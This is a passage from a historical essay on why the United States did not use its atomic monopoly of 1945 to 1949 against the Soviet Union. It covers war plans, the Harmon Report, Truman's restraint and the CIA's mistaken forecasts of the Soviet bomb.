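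In November 1947 they approved its successor, Broiler. The target list called for 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. If that did not stop Soviet war production, the air force would repeat the attack. Few officers knew how many bombs existed, and the planners expected to have at least 100. The United States had 13 that June and about 50 a year later. Air force leaders also privately accepted that some B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions.

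The planners produced two more plans in 1948. Halfmoon was an emergency plan for fighting alongside Britain and Canada. Gentile reports that in Crankshaft they discussed killing civilians on a huge scale, instead of attacking industry, to break the Soviet will to fight. They decided against this because nobody understood how the killing would affect the survivors' will. They still planned to burn cities, but did not know whether this would make the Soviet Union surrender.

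By the end of 1948 the current plan was Trojan, which covered the year to June 1949. Strategic Air Command would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs, and then continue with both atomic and conventional bombs. Like the earlier plans, it was for a war that the Soviet Union had started.

### The Harmon Report

On 25 October 1948, the same month as Denfeld's criticism, the secretary of defence asked the Joint Chiefs what Trojan's opening attack would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The committee finished in May 1949, and its findings, usually known as the Harmon Report, appear in the Joint Chiefs' *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*.

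Because its instructions excluded the question of whether the bombers would get through, the committee had to assume that every planned bomb would reach its target area. It also assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Its estimates therefore describe a completely successful attack.

Even so, the Soviet Union would lose only 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, and could repair some of the damage if no further attacks followed. Oil refining would suffer most, and high-grade aviation fuel would soon run short. As many as 2.7 million people would die, and another 4 million would be casualties, out of 28 million living in the 70 cities. The Soviet state had survived the war against Germany, which killed roughly 27 million of its citizens.

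The committee did not expect the bombing to cause a surrender or seriously weaken the leadership's hold on the people. It thought most Soviet citizens would take the bombing as proof that their government's propaganda was true, and would be more willing to fight. A minority might see a chance to escape oppression, but they would have little effect on the war unless the Allies moved quickly to help them.

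The committee also found that the bombs would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance rapidly into selected parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken afterwards as it ran short of fuel, and then of aircraft and other equipment, but nobody could say when, because this depended mostly on how much the Soviet Union had stored before the war. The committee relied on a forecast of the Soviet campaigns that left out the effect of the bombs. The intelligence officers who made it did not know when or how heavily the United States would use its bombs.

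People who think the monopoly was weak usually quote this half of the report, but the other half is much more favourable to the bomb. The committee called it the only means of rapidly inflicting shock and serious damage on vital parts of the Soviet war machine. It said an early atomic offensive would make every other Allied operation easier and could greatly reduce casualties. It wrote that the advantages of early use for American security "would be transcending", and it wanted every reasonable effort made to prepare for the prompt delivery of as many bombs as possible.

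The two halves are consistent if the war is long. Atomic bombs would not make Stalin surrender in the first month, but they would leave his army short of fuel when the Allies came back to fight it. The bomb was therefore very valuable to a country already at war with the Soviet Union, but less useful to one deciding whether to start a war, because western Europe would probably fall before the Allies returned. The committee also expected the bombing to make the Soviet Union retaliate as fully as it could, and to make the peace harder to manage.

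The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with most of this in July 1949, but they drafted a covering memorandum with several reservations. They pointed out that selected industries, such as oil, would lose much more than 30 to 40 per cent, and that so much destruction in so short a time would slow repairs. They described the conclusions about morale as "informed opinions", probably the best available, on a subject that did not allow a firm answer. They thought the Soviet Union would use whatever weapons of mass destruction it had, whatever the United States did.

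Most of these reservations made the bomb look stronger, but the last made it look weaker. The Joint Chiefs noted that the whole evaluation depended on successful delivery, which others were studying separately, and they intended to revise the conclusions once they had an estimate of how many bombs would reach their targets. That study came only in 1950, so the Harmon Report gave them no estimate during the monopoly of what their attack would probably achieve.

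### If only half the bombs arrived

In 1945 the Army Air Forces assumed that 48 per cent of atomic bombs would be effective. At that rate, if damage fell in proportion to the number of effective bombs, Trojan would have destroyed roughly 14 to 19 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity and killed up to 1.3 million people.

The damage would probably have fallen by less than this, because bombs dropped on the same city partly destroy the same things. If the United States had sent one bomb to each of the 70 areas, with a 48 per cent chance of success each time, it would have hit about 34 of them. If it had sent two to each, both would have failed 27 per cent of the time (0.52 × 0.52), and it would have hit about 51. This assumes that failures are independent, but a week of bad weather or an unexpectedly good Soviet radar network would have stopped many bombers together.

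The same percentage roughly shows how the American position changed from one summer to the next. The table assumes no shortage of aircraft, which favors the United States.

| Summer | Bombs held | Effective bombs at 48% | Enough for the 15 priority cities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 4 | No |
| 1947 | 13 | 6 | No |
| 1948 | 50 | 24 | Only at one bomb per city, as Groves's reply implied |
| 1949 | 170 | 82 | Yes, even at the air force's 39 bombs |

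The 48 per cent figure could be wrong in either direction. The planners seem to have counted every lost bomber as a lost bomb, although a bomber shot down on the way home has already dropped its bomb. But they also assumed much better aim than the crews managed at Dayton.

The table weakens the case for an ultimatum. Russell made most of his public case for threats before 1948, when the United States could not have carried out a serious atomic campaign. By the time it could have, the monopoly had about a year left. An ultimatum can work with few bombs if the other side believes there are many, and the secrecy around the stockpile would have helped. But Stalin might have refused, and an American president would then have had to start a war against the largest country in the world with about a dozen bombs.

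### Was the shortage a choice?

The obvious objection is that the United States had few bombs because it did not try very hard to make more. The planners of September 1945 noted that there was no approved programme for producing atomic bombs, and Groves told them that they were requesting too many. According to Moody's *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), the government decided to develop a strong atomic striking force only at the end of 1947, and tight budgets then held it back.

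Truman set those budgets. For the year to June 1950 he wanted to spend no more than $15 billion on the armed forces. The services asked for $29 billion, and then calculated that they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain what they had. In January 1949 he asked Congress for $14.24 billion. Battle explains that Truman feared a military build-up would provoke the Soviet Union into war.

The country could have afforded more bombs. The atomic project cost $2.05 billion from 1940 to the middle of 1946, according to Norris and colleagues. Spending that much again over three years would have taken less than 5 per cent of a $15 billion defence budget each year. Bombers, bases and trained crews would have cost extra, but Truman chose to spend much less than the armed forces wanted.

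More money could not have solved every problem at once. Moody argues that the United States lacked the organisation, resources and technical knowledge for a strategic air force until some time after the war. In 1946 the bomb project had trouble making parts for its existing bombs, and more money would not have produced the levitated core quickly.

The supply of plutonium and uranium may also have limited how fast the American stockpile could grow. According to the Department of Energy, the United States built 123 bombs in 1949 and 264 in 1950, but the stockpile grew by almost the same number each year, 120 and then 129, because the country retired 135 older bombs in 1950. The department counts a bomb as retired when it is converted into a newer type, so much of the increase in production may have been old nuclear material going into better bombs. If so, faster growth would have required new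 reactors and enrichment plants, which take years to build.

After Sandstone, a crash programme might, at a generous guess, have doubled the number of bombs the United States added between June 1948 and August 1949. It actually added about 140. Another 140 would have given it about 330 when the monopoly ended, instead of 190. At 48 per cent, nearly 160 would have been effective, or more than two for each of Trojan's 70 target areas.

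If every step in building the arsenal had come one year sooner, including the new designs, the United States would have had 170 bombs during the Berlin crisis of 1948 and about 300 a year later. But the government would have had to begin preparing for an atomic war almost as soon as the Second World War ended, when the public wanted its soldiers home.

Even then, the extra bombs would mainly have reduced the doubt about whether the attack could be delivered in full. The Harmon committee had already assumed full delivery and still reached bleak findings, so the extra bombs would not have protected Paris.

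Advocates of war can fairly reply that the committee judged only the opening attack and accepted that further attacks could increase the damage. By 1949 the United States was adding about ten bombs a month, while the Soviet Union had no means of bombing American factories. In a war lasting several years, the American advantage would have kept growing. The United States would probably have won, but it would then have had to liberate western Europe, possibly after bombing parts of it, and occupy enough of the Soviet Union to prevent another attempt to build a bomb.

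The claim that the advantage was not decisive is right about a quick victory but doubtful about a long war. It also explains less about what American leaders did. A shortage can hold people back only if they know about it, and neither Truman before 1947 nor the officers who wrote Broiler knew how bad it was. When the numbers improved in 1949, the government did not move towards preventive war. A government that wanted to use its monopoly to dominate the world would also have had a strong reason to build bombs as fast as it could from 1945, and Truman's did not.

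## The view that politics and morality held the government back

Truman may have been slow to build bombs because he did not want to use them. On this explanation, he hated the bomb and kept it away from his generals, while voters, allies and common moral beliefs would have made it hard for any American government to start a war. Good evidence supports each of these restraints, but they worked mainly against starting a war. Truman's government always kept the option of using the bomb if the Soviet Union started one.

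### Truman's own aversion

Under the order of 25 July 1945 for the atomic attacks on Japan, the air force was to keep dropping bombs, without limit, as soon as the project could supply them. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that a third bomb might be ready by 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, connects this reply with Truman's statement to his cabinet the same day that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids".

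Truman gave up little by ordering the halt, because Japan had offered to surrender that morning. But he went on talking about the bomb in the same way. In a speech he drafted for a press dinner in December 1945, he justified the bombings as a way to save lives and also called them "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein suggests a possible reason for Truman's unease. In late July Truman had written in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one", and that he had told his secretary of war to spare women and children. Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein thinks Truman really believed this. If so, Truman learned what he had approved only after the bombing.

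His remarks were much the same in 1948, when relations with Moscow were far worse. That spring he told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not want to use atomic bombs again, "ever". When the commissioners described the Sandstone tests to him in May, he said the improved stockpile was enough to wipe out a good part of the world. He added that if Stalin could only see one of these bombs, there would be no question of another war. So he did see a use for the bomb, which was to deter a Soviet attack.

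Truman explained himself most fully on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when Forrestal came to the White House to ask that the armed forces be given physical and legal custody of the bombs. Forrestal argued that soldiers had to handle a weapon regularly to use it well, that divided control invited confusion in a surprise attack, and that the military could store the bombs where it would need them. As Wellerstein (2025) recounts, Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after customers complain. Truman answered that nobody should use it "unless we absolutely have to" and that "this isn't a military weapon". He said it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's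 request.

This account comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had argued against Forrestal at the meeting and won. Forrestal's much shorter note, published by the National Security Archive as *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), has Truman saying only that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. That could reflect a wish for control more than horror of the weapon. But Wallace's diary and Truman's draft speech independently support Lilienthal's account.

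The main evidence against this view is that Truman had let the air force destroy two cities and never promised not to do it again. In September 1948 military leaders briefed him on plans to store atomic bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. He told them he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that nobody should doubt he would if it became necessary. Later that day his budget director told Lilienthal that Forrestal was pushing the president hard to decide that he would use the bomb, so far without much success.

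Despite his aversion to using the bomb, Truman might well have used it if the Soviet army had invaded western Europe, but it is very hard to imagine him starting a war with it. His aversion explains less about why he never sent Stalin an ultimatum, since a leader can threaten something he would hate to do if he expects the other side to give way. But if Stalin had refused, Truman would have had to order the attack, and he knew what that was like because he was the only living person who had given such an order.

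### Civilian custody and NSC-30

Forrestal had to ask for the bombs because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had put them in civilian hands. According to Lilienthal's notes in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), he read aloud at the July meeting the provision that let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces "from time to time", as he judged necessary. The law therefore restrained the generals but not Truman, who could have ordered every bomb handed over.

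This still mattered, because several of the people under him were more willing to use the bomb than he was. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War*, reports that during the Berlin crisis Forrestal and the air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, recommended that Truman consider carrying out the Broiler war plan. Neither man had custody of the bombs. Silverstone treats the recommendation as a proposal for preventive war, which may go too far, since Broiler was a plan for a war started by the Soviet Union.

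Truman defended civilian custody of atomic weapons on principle. In a public statement of 24 July 1948, which the Truman Library (1948) reproduces, he said that a free society places civil authority above the military and that the weapons therefore belonged with civilians. He also said he had directed every effort towards keeping the American lead in atomic energy and its military uses.

It was less clear who could order an attack. In May 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked the National Security Council to settle the question. He listed as one possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might use atomic weapons on their own initiative. A State Department official thought the president, the council and the Joint Chiefs had to hold the authority jointly. The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”* treats these exchanges as evidence that nobody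 yet took the president's sole authority for granted. Royall also wrote that the military had been assuming it would use the bomb in the next war, but that people "in some quarters" were questioning this on moral grounds.

The National Security Council replied in September with NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president alone. It told the armed forces to be ready to use the weapons and to plan for doing so, but advised against deciding in advance whether to use them, for reasons that had little to do with restraint. The council thought that the military would plan for atomic war anyway, and that a formal decision might confront the American public with a moral question before an emergency made the answer obvious. It also feared that the slightest sign of hesitation could provoke a Soviet attack, and it considered any one-sided limit on the bomb "dangerously delusive"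 until there was effective international control.

NSC-30 therefore removed the danger that a general would start an atomic war, but left the president as free as before. It may even have made him less able to hold back in a crisis. John Hickerson, the head of the State Department's office of European affairs, warned that incomplete planning could force the president into a rash decision at a few hours' notice. The plan available to him would have been Halfmoon or, later, Trojan, which opened with an atomic attack on Soviet cities.

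### Voters, Congress and allies

By the spring of 1946 a majority of Americans told Gallup that the Soviet Union was building up its forces to rule the world, and that majority grew over the next few years. The table shows what Americans thought should be done about it. The first figure comes from Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), and the rest come from Gallup polls that Silverstone collected.

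| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the war | Do you approve of the atomic bombing of Japan? | About 86% approved |
| April 1946 | Should the United States go on making atomic bombs? | Yes 61%, no 30% |
| August–September 1947 | How should the United States deal with Russia? | Stay friendly without too many concessions 50%, have as little as possible to do with it 21%, make no special effort 18%, stay friendly even at the cost of many concessions 6% |
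| October 1947 | Should the United States go on making atomic bombs? | Yes 70%, no 26% |
| July 1950 | Should the United States declare war on Russia now? | Yes 15%, no 79% |
| August 1954 | Should it go to war while it still has the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs? | Agree 13%, disagree 76% |

These answers suggest that Americans liked having the bomb and did not want to start a war with it. But the pollsters of 1947 did not offer war as an option, and the two polls that asked about it directly came after the monopoly ended, when Soviet bombs would have made a war look more dangerous. Support for war might have been higher during the monopoly, though it would have had to be several times higher to reach a majority. Gallup also did not ask people for their reasons, and they may have feared the consequences of a war more than they objected to it morally.

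Once a war had begun, public opinion might have pushed Truman to use the bomb. In a memorandum of 14 September 1948 commenting on NSC-30, George Allen, the assistant secretary of state for public affairs, wrote that the public "might force the use of atomic weapons" even if the president were against it, because Americans would not accept deaths among their own that a shorter war could have prevented.

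Only Congress can declare war, and some people thought this alone ruled out a preventive one. Kennan argued much later that such a war needs secrecy and quick decisions, which the American separation of powers does not allow. His argument applies to a surprise attack but not to an ultimatum, which has to be public. Congress could have debated Russell's terms openly, and a vote in favour would have made the threat more believable. But the votes would have been hard to find, since members would have been agreeing to fight if Stalin refused.

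The United States also needed its allies. It depended on British airfields, and under a wartime agreement neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. The United States persuaded Britain to give up this veto in January 1948. In 1947 and early 1948, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, American nuclear diplomacy focused more directly on Britain than on the Soviet Union. Even without the veto, Britain could have refused the use of its airfields. It had reason to do so if the United States was starting the war, because Soviet bombers could reach London far more easily than New York.

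But the allies wanted the United States to keep the bomb. The National Security Council believed that western Europe felt safe largely because of it, and that "every sound citizen" there would condemn the United States if it gave up the bomb for moral reasons. These American officials cited no European polls, but their view is plausible because the bomb was these countries' main protection against the Soviet army. Western Europeans could want an American threat to defend them and still dread one that might start a war on their territory.

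### The nuclear taboo and the norm against preventive war

Today many people consider any use of nuclear weapons unthinkable. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this the nuclear taboo, a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the shared belief that first use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has done it since 1945. On her account the taboo did not exist in 1945. Most American leaders saw Hiroshima as a continuation of the bombing they had been doing for years, and the first protests came only from pacifists, some church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. The taboo began to emerge in the 1950s, so it cannot explain much about the years of monopoly.

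The taboo against using nuclear weapons seems to have been mostly a result of their non-use in these years, rather than its cause. Tannenwald argues that Truman helped create the conditions for the taboo by treating the bomb as a special weapon and keeping it from the military. In August 1948 a United Nations commission put atomic bombs in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", together with lethal chemical and biological weapons. Each year without another atomic attack, whatever the reason, strengthened the expectation that there would not be one, so on this view even the shortage of bombs contributed to the taboo.

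American officials worried that people would put the bomb in the same class as poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War had largely avoided using, and they fought the idea. Groves and the War Department tried to play down reports of radiation sickness in Japan. In June 1948 Symington said that losing a war because the United States had withheld the bomb for humanitarian reasons would be "the greatest disservice to civilization" in history (quoted in Tannenwald, 2009, *Hiroshima and the origins of the nuclear taboo*). He was probably responding to people who had proposed withholding it.

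The belief that the United States should not start a war was older and stronger. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's former secretary of state, said that democracies do not make preventive attacks "except with great difficulty". Henry Stimson, who had overseen the atomic project as secretary of war, called preventive war against the Soviet Union "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would be "tragically miscast" as conquerors. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote in 1948 that Americans could accept war as a natural catastrophe or as another nation's crime, but not as the planned result of their own policy. The belief also affected people who disagreed with it. Gentile thinks military leaders were cryptic about preventive war because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

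Not everyone felt bound by this ideal. Late in 1945 the intelligence committee of the Joint Chiefs recommended an atomic strike on the Soviet Union if its industry and science showed that it might eventually be able to attack the United States or defend itself against an American attack. Burnham argued that if war was coming, a sudden blow that would save lives was morally obligatory. In 1946 Groves said that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it could threaten them. His wording suggests that he did not think Americans were that realistic.

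Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the norm mattered. Silverstone reads Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* as the one major study that firmly credits democratic norms with preventing the war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, lists several explanations and calls the strong moral aversion to starting a war "probably" the most important. It also gives some weight to Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made war seem less necessary. Silverstone is more doubtful about the role of morality because he thinks the United States had so few bombs before 1949 that its moral limits were "never truly put to the test".

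Silverstone's objection is strong but incomplete, because the shortage itself needs explaining. He accepts that Truman never began a crash programme to build a force for preventive war. Moral beliefs may have influenced that earlier decision. If no president could seriously consider starting a war, no president would pay for the bombers and bombs needed to start one, and the shortage would partly be a result of the norm. No document proves this, and Truman's wish for small budgets could have had the same effect. Truman said nothing in public about the proposals for preventive war until after the monopoly ended. He then called such wars the weapons of dictators in a 1950 broadcast, and his officials rejected them in the strategy paper NSC-68.

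### Did it matter who held the monopoly?

If these restraints were decisive, the world was fortunate that the United States got the bomb first. In 1945 the United States was a satisfied state, meaning that it broadly liked the existing international order. It wanted no Soviet territory, and it had an undamaged economy and friendly governments across western Europe, much of which it could have lost in a war. A revisionist dictator, who wanted to overturn that order, would have had more to gain from conquest, no election to lose and less need to worry about what his subjects thought of mass killing.

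The political scientist Randall Schweller gives the argument some historical support. He found that non-democratic states had started every preventive war by a great power, from Sparta's war against Athens to Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. In his view, citizens who have to pay for a war resist an unprovoked one, and democratic leaders have to respect citizens' moral values. But very few great powers were democracies for most of that history, so non-democracies would have started most of the wars on his list even if democracy had no such effect. Smaller democracies have also used force preventively. Silverstone counts Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example.

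It is also doubtful that being satisfied makes a state peaceful. Sparta fought because it feared the growth of Athenian power. A country that likes its position has a lot to lose when a rival catches up, and this is the usual motive for preventive war. *Rethinking the Bomb* argues that American governments have persistently tried to escape the limits that nuclear weapons place on their freedom of action, sometimes by discouraging the use of these weapons and sometimes by seeking superiority in them. Truman's statement of July 1948 fits this description, since he wanted international control of the bomb and wanted to stay ahead until he got it.

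The Iraq war of 2003 is the best evidence that the American norm against preventive war was not permanent. The administration of George W. Bush argued that Iraq might one day use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists, and 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House of Representatives voted to authorise force. The Carnegie Council's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), which announces a later book by Silverstone, asks how a norm that had once been "unassailable" became powerless. The United States was still a democracy and broadly satisfied with the world, but it had recently suffered the attacks of September 2001, and Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union in the 1940s, had no army that could invade Western Europe. A democracy's reluctance to start a war apparently depends a good deal on how frightened it is and how heavy it expects its losses to be.

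The monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows that a government can have a uniquely powerful weapon, watch a hostile rival work on the same weapon, and still not attack. This one case cannot establish which factor was responsible, because the United States was a democracy, was broadly satisfied with its position, had few bombs and faced a huge army in Europe, all at the same time. Suppose the theory that the holder's character decided the outcome gives a 95 per cent chance that the United States would hold back, and the rival theory that the military situation would have stopped anyone gives a 90 per cent chance. Somebody who thought the two theories equally likely before seeing the United States hold back should afterwards give the first a probability of just over 51 per cent.

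A dictatorship with an atomic monopoly would have been a much better test of this view, but there has never been one. Imagining Stalin in Truman's place, as people often do, changes more than the type of government, because Stalin also had the strongest army in Europe, which could have occupied what the bombs had damaged. If he had then dominated the continent, his army might explain it just as well as his character.

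The outcome may also have depended on Truman personally. NSC-30 left the decision to use the bomb to him alone, and two months later he faced an election that most observers expected him to lose. His opponent, Thomas Dewey, would have faced the same voters, allies and law, but he would have lacked Truman's memory of Hiroshima and, by the following summer, would have had many more bombs.

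## The view that leaders misjudged how long the monopoly would last

At the time of the November 1948 election, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb until the middle of 1953, after the next presidential term had ended. A president who believed this could leave the choice between a war and a Soviet bomb to his successor. On this explanation, the American government thought it had several more years to decide whether to let its monopoly end, and it had not decided when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

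Officials certainly got the date wrong. It is harder to show that they would have acted differently if they had got it right.

### The forecasts

In June 1945, before the first test, a group of atomic project scientists led by James Franck warned the government that it could not keep the discovery secret indefinitely. They thought that hiding the bomb instead of dropping it on Japan might gain the United States several years before other countries began production.

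Groves was much more relaxed. At a public meeting in Washington in December 1945, he said the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren". An early analysis of atomic weapons, in an archive kept by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, took him to mean that a country like Russia would need many years to repeat the American work. Its author had little doubt that Soviet scientists could rediscover the physics, but thought the hard part would be manufacturing the explosive material and designing the bomb.

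The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947, was responsible for official forecasting. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces most of the forecasts below. The details for July and September 1949 come from the National Security Archive.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
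| 1 June 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, possibly mid-1950 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | American inter-agency committee | Most probably mid-1953, possibly mid-1950 |
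| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, possibly mid-1950 |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

The American forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. Analysts issued the last one three weeks after the Soviet test, which they did not know about because they had so little contact with scientific intelligence. Their office wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, and Steury finds that it devoted none to the Soviet bomb. It was busy with Berlin, the Italian elections and Soviet intentions in general.

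Some of the information they did have was true but misleading, because the Soviet project could be far behind its own ambitious timetable and still be moving fast. The CIA's July 1948 memorandum to Truman, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentioned that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" the previous summer. This may well have been right. According to Holloway, the first test came twenty months after the target date the Soviet government had set in 1946, so Stalin had wanted a bomb by about the beginning of 1948.

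In October 1949 Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months" and had not been taken by surprise. He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had thought possible. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the date the analysts had considered most probable, which was nearly four years after the actual Soviet test.

### How the Soviet Union did it in four years

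Stalin's decree of August 1945 put the Soviet bomb project under a special committee headed by Lavrenti Beria, his secret-police chief. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the scientific work. The interior ministry ran the plants and used prisoners to build them and mine uranium.

Kurchatov's team needed plutonium for the first bomb, but plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it by exposing uranium to neutrons, and a chemical plant then separates it from the remaining uranium and the radioactive waste. Kurchatov started a small experimental reactor in Moscow in December 1946. The first large production reactor, in the Urals, followed in June 1948.

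Soviet intelligence had at least two sources among the physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had become a British subject, did many of the theoretical calculations for the first weapons. Theodore Hall was a young American who worked on the plutonium bomb. Neither knew about the other, so the Soviets could check one man's reports against the other's.

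They supplied a design that worked. According to the blog Lynceans, the first Soviet bomb released about 22 kilotons and may have been very similar to Fat Man. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect an Atomic Bomb* recounts that Beria telephoned an observer at the test site who had also seen the American tests of 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

The National Security Archive, drawing on Holloway's history of the Soviet project, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the first test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spies, close to the British forecast. The CIA's most probable date would still have been two or three years too late, so espionage can account for at most about half of the error. The analysts had made no allowance for espionage, and they continued to deny that the Soviet Union had benefited from spying on the American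 project until at least July 1950, when Fuchs was already in prison.

Spies could not supply the plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor. The reactor needed large amounts of very pure uranium metal, and German specialists helped produce it. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made the metal for the Nazi government, left for the Soviet Union in 1945 with six colleagues and set up production at Elektrostal, east of Moscow. Others, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, worked near the Black Sea on separating uranium isotopes, which mattered more for later bombs. Western intelligence knew a surprising amount about this work. In 1946 the German physicist Adolf Krebs returned from a job interview with Riehl, went to western Berlin and described uranium work "on a production scale".

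Even with all this help, the Soviet project moved at about the American speed. The Trinity test came thirty-one and a half months after the first American reactor started in December 1942, and the Soviet test came thirty-two months after Kurchatov's first reactor started. In their worst case, the analysts of June 1947 assumed that the Soviet Union might have just reached the American position of December 1942. They added the time the Americans had taken from there and arrived at January 1950. If they had known that Kurchatov's reactor had started five months earlier, the same calculation would have given them August 1949.

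The dates suggest that American experience was an excellent guide to how long the Soviet project would take, but the analysts used it only for their earliest date and expected the Soviet Union to take much longer. Steury, by contrast, thinks that American experience was not a valid guide and that relying on it contributed to the failure.

### Buying up the uranium

They expected this mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and the United States had been working to keep it short. During the war the Americans and British had set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium abroad, above all in the Belgian Congo. Steury reports that the Trust quickly gained control of the sources outside the United States. After April 1946 there were also restrictions on exporting equipment that could help the Soviet Union produce uranium.

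The policy did secure the best ore. By Steury's account, the United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Producing a ton of uranium from such poor ore meant mining at least 50 tons of it, instead of about two tons of the rich ore. This made uranium more expensive, but the Soviet government could afford it because it used forced labour and gave the bomb top priority. By 1946 the Soviet Union was working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. It also had ore from the Joachimsthal mines in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets later admitted that uranium captured at the end of the war had saved them at least a year.

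The policy may have done more damage to American forecasting than to the Soviet project. The analysts took their figures for Soviet uranium from prewar geological surveys and trusted them over better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. A month later it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and a shipment in July 1947 went to Riehl's plant.

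The analysts calculated from the quantity of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, apparently for two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that it had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, including what was still in the ground, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. They decided that the Soviet Union could not sustain a programme of this size and that the programme was going badly, though they could have concluded instead that the geological estimate was too low.

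The analysts made a similar choice in the summer of 1949. Their estimate, since published by the National Security Archive, listed evidence that the Soviet Union had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. They allowed for this in their earliest date for a Soviet bomb, mid-1950. But they suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant "before they had anything to extract". In fact the Soviet production reactor had been running for a year.

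After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He blamed estimates of Soviet uranium that rested entirely on geological reasoning.

Secrecy had not lengthened the lead much either. Fuchs and Hall had passed on the essentials of the design before Stalin signed his decree. In the same month as the decree, the American government published an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, from which foreign scientists could learn in outline which methods had worked. The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible, which may have been the most useful fact, because Kurchatov's team did not have to wonder, as the Americans had, whether the effort would come to nothing.

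### Alert number 112

The United States detected the Soviet test because a few officials had prepared for it long before it seemed likely. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted a detection system to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army chief of staff, told the air force to create one. According to the National Security Archive, an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, with aircraft carrying filters to catch radioactive dust.

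On 3 September 1949 a B-29 equipped for weather research flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska, and technicians found traces of radioactivity on its filters. This was the detection network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

Officials had good reason to be sceptical that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Their detection system had never detected one, their intelligence service was forecasting the first Soviet bomb for 1953, and a reactor accident could also have put radioactive material into the air. Truman was slow to believe the news.

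Chemists could tell whether the debris came from a bomb or a reactor because a bomb creates nearly all its fission products, the fragments of split atoms, at the same instant, while in a reactor they build up over months. Each kind decays at its own rate, so the proportions left in a sample show its age. If different kinds give the same age, they probably came from one explosion. Los Alamos found that most of the radioactivity in its samples came from fission products that were probably no more than a month old. The air force's specialists concluded that someone had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

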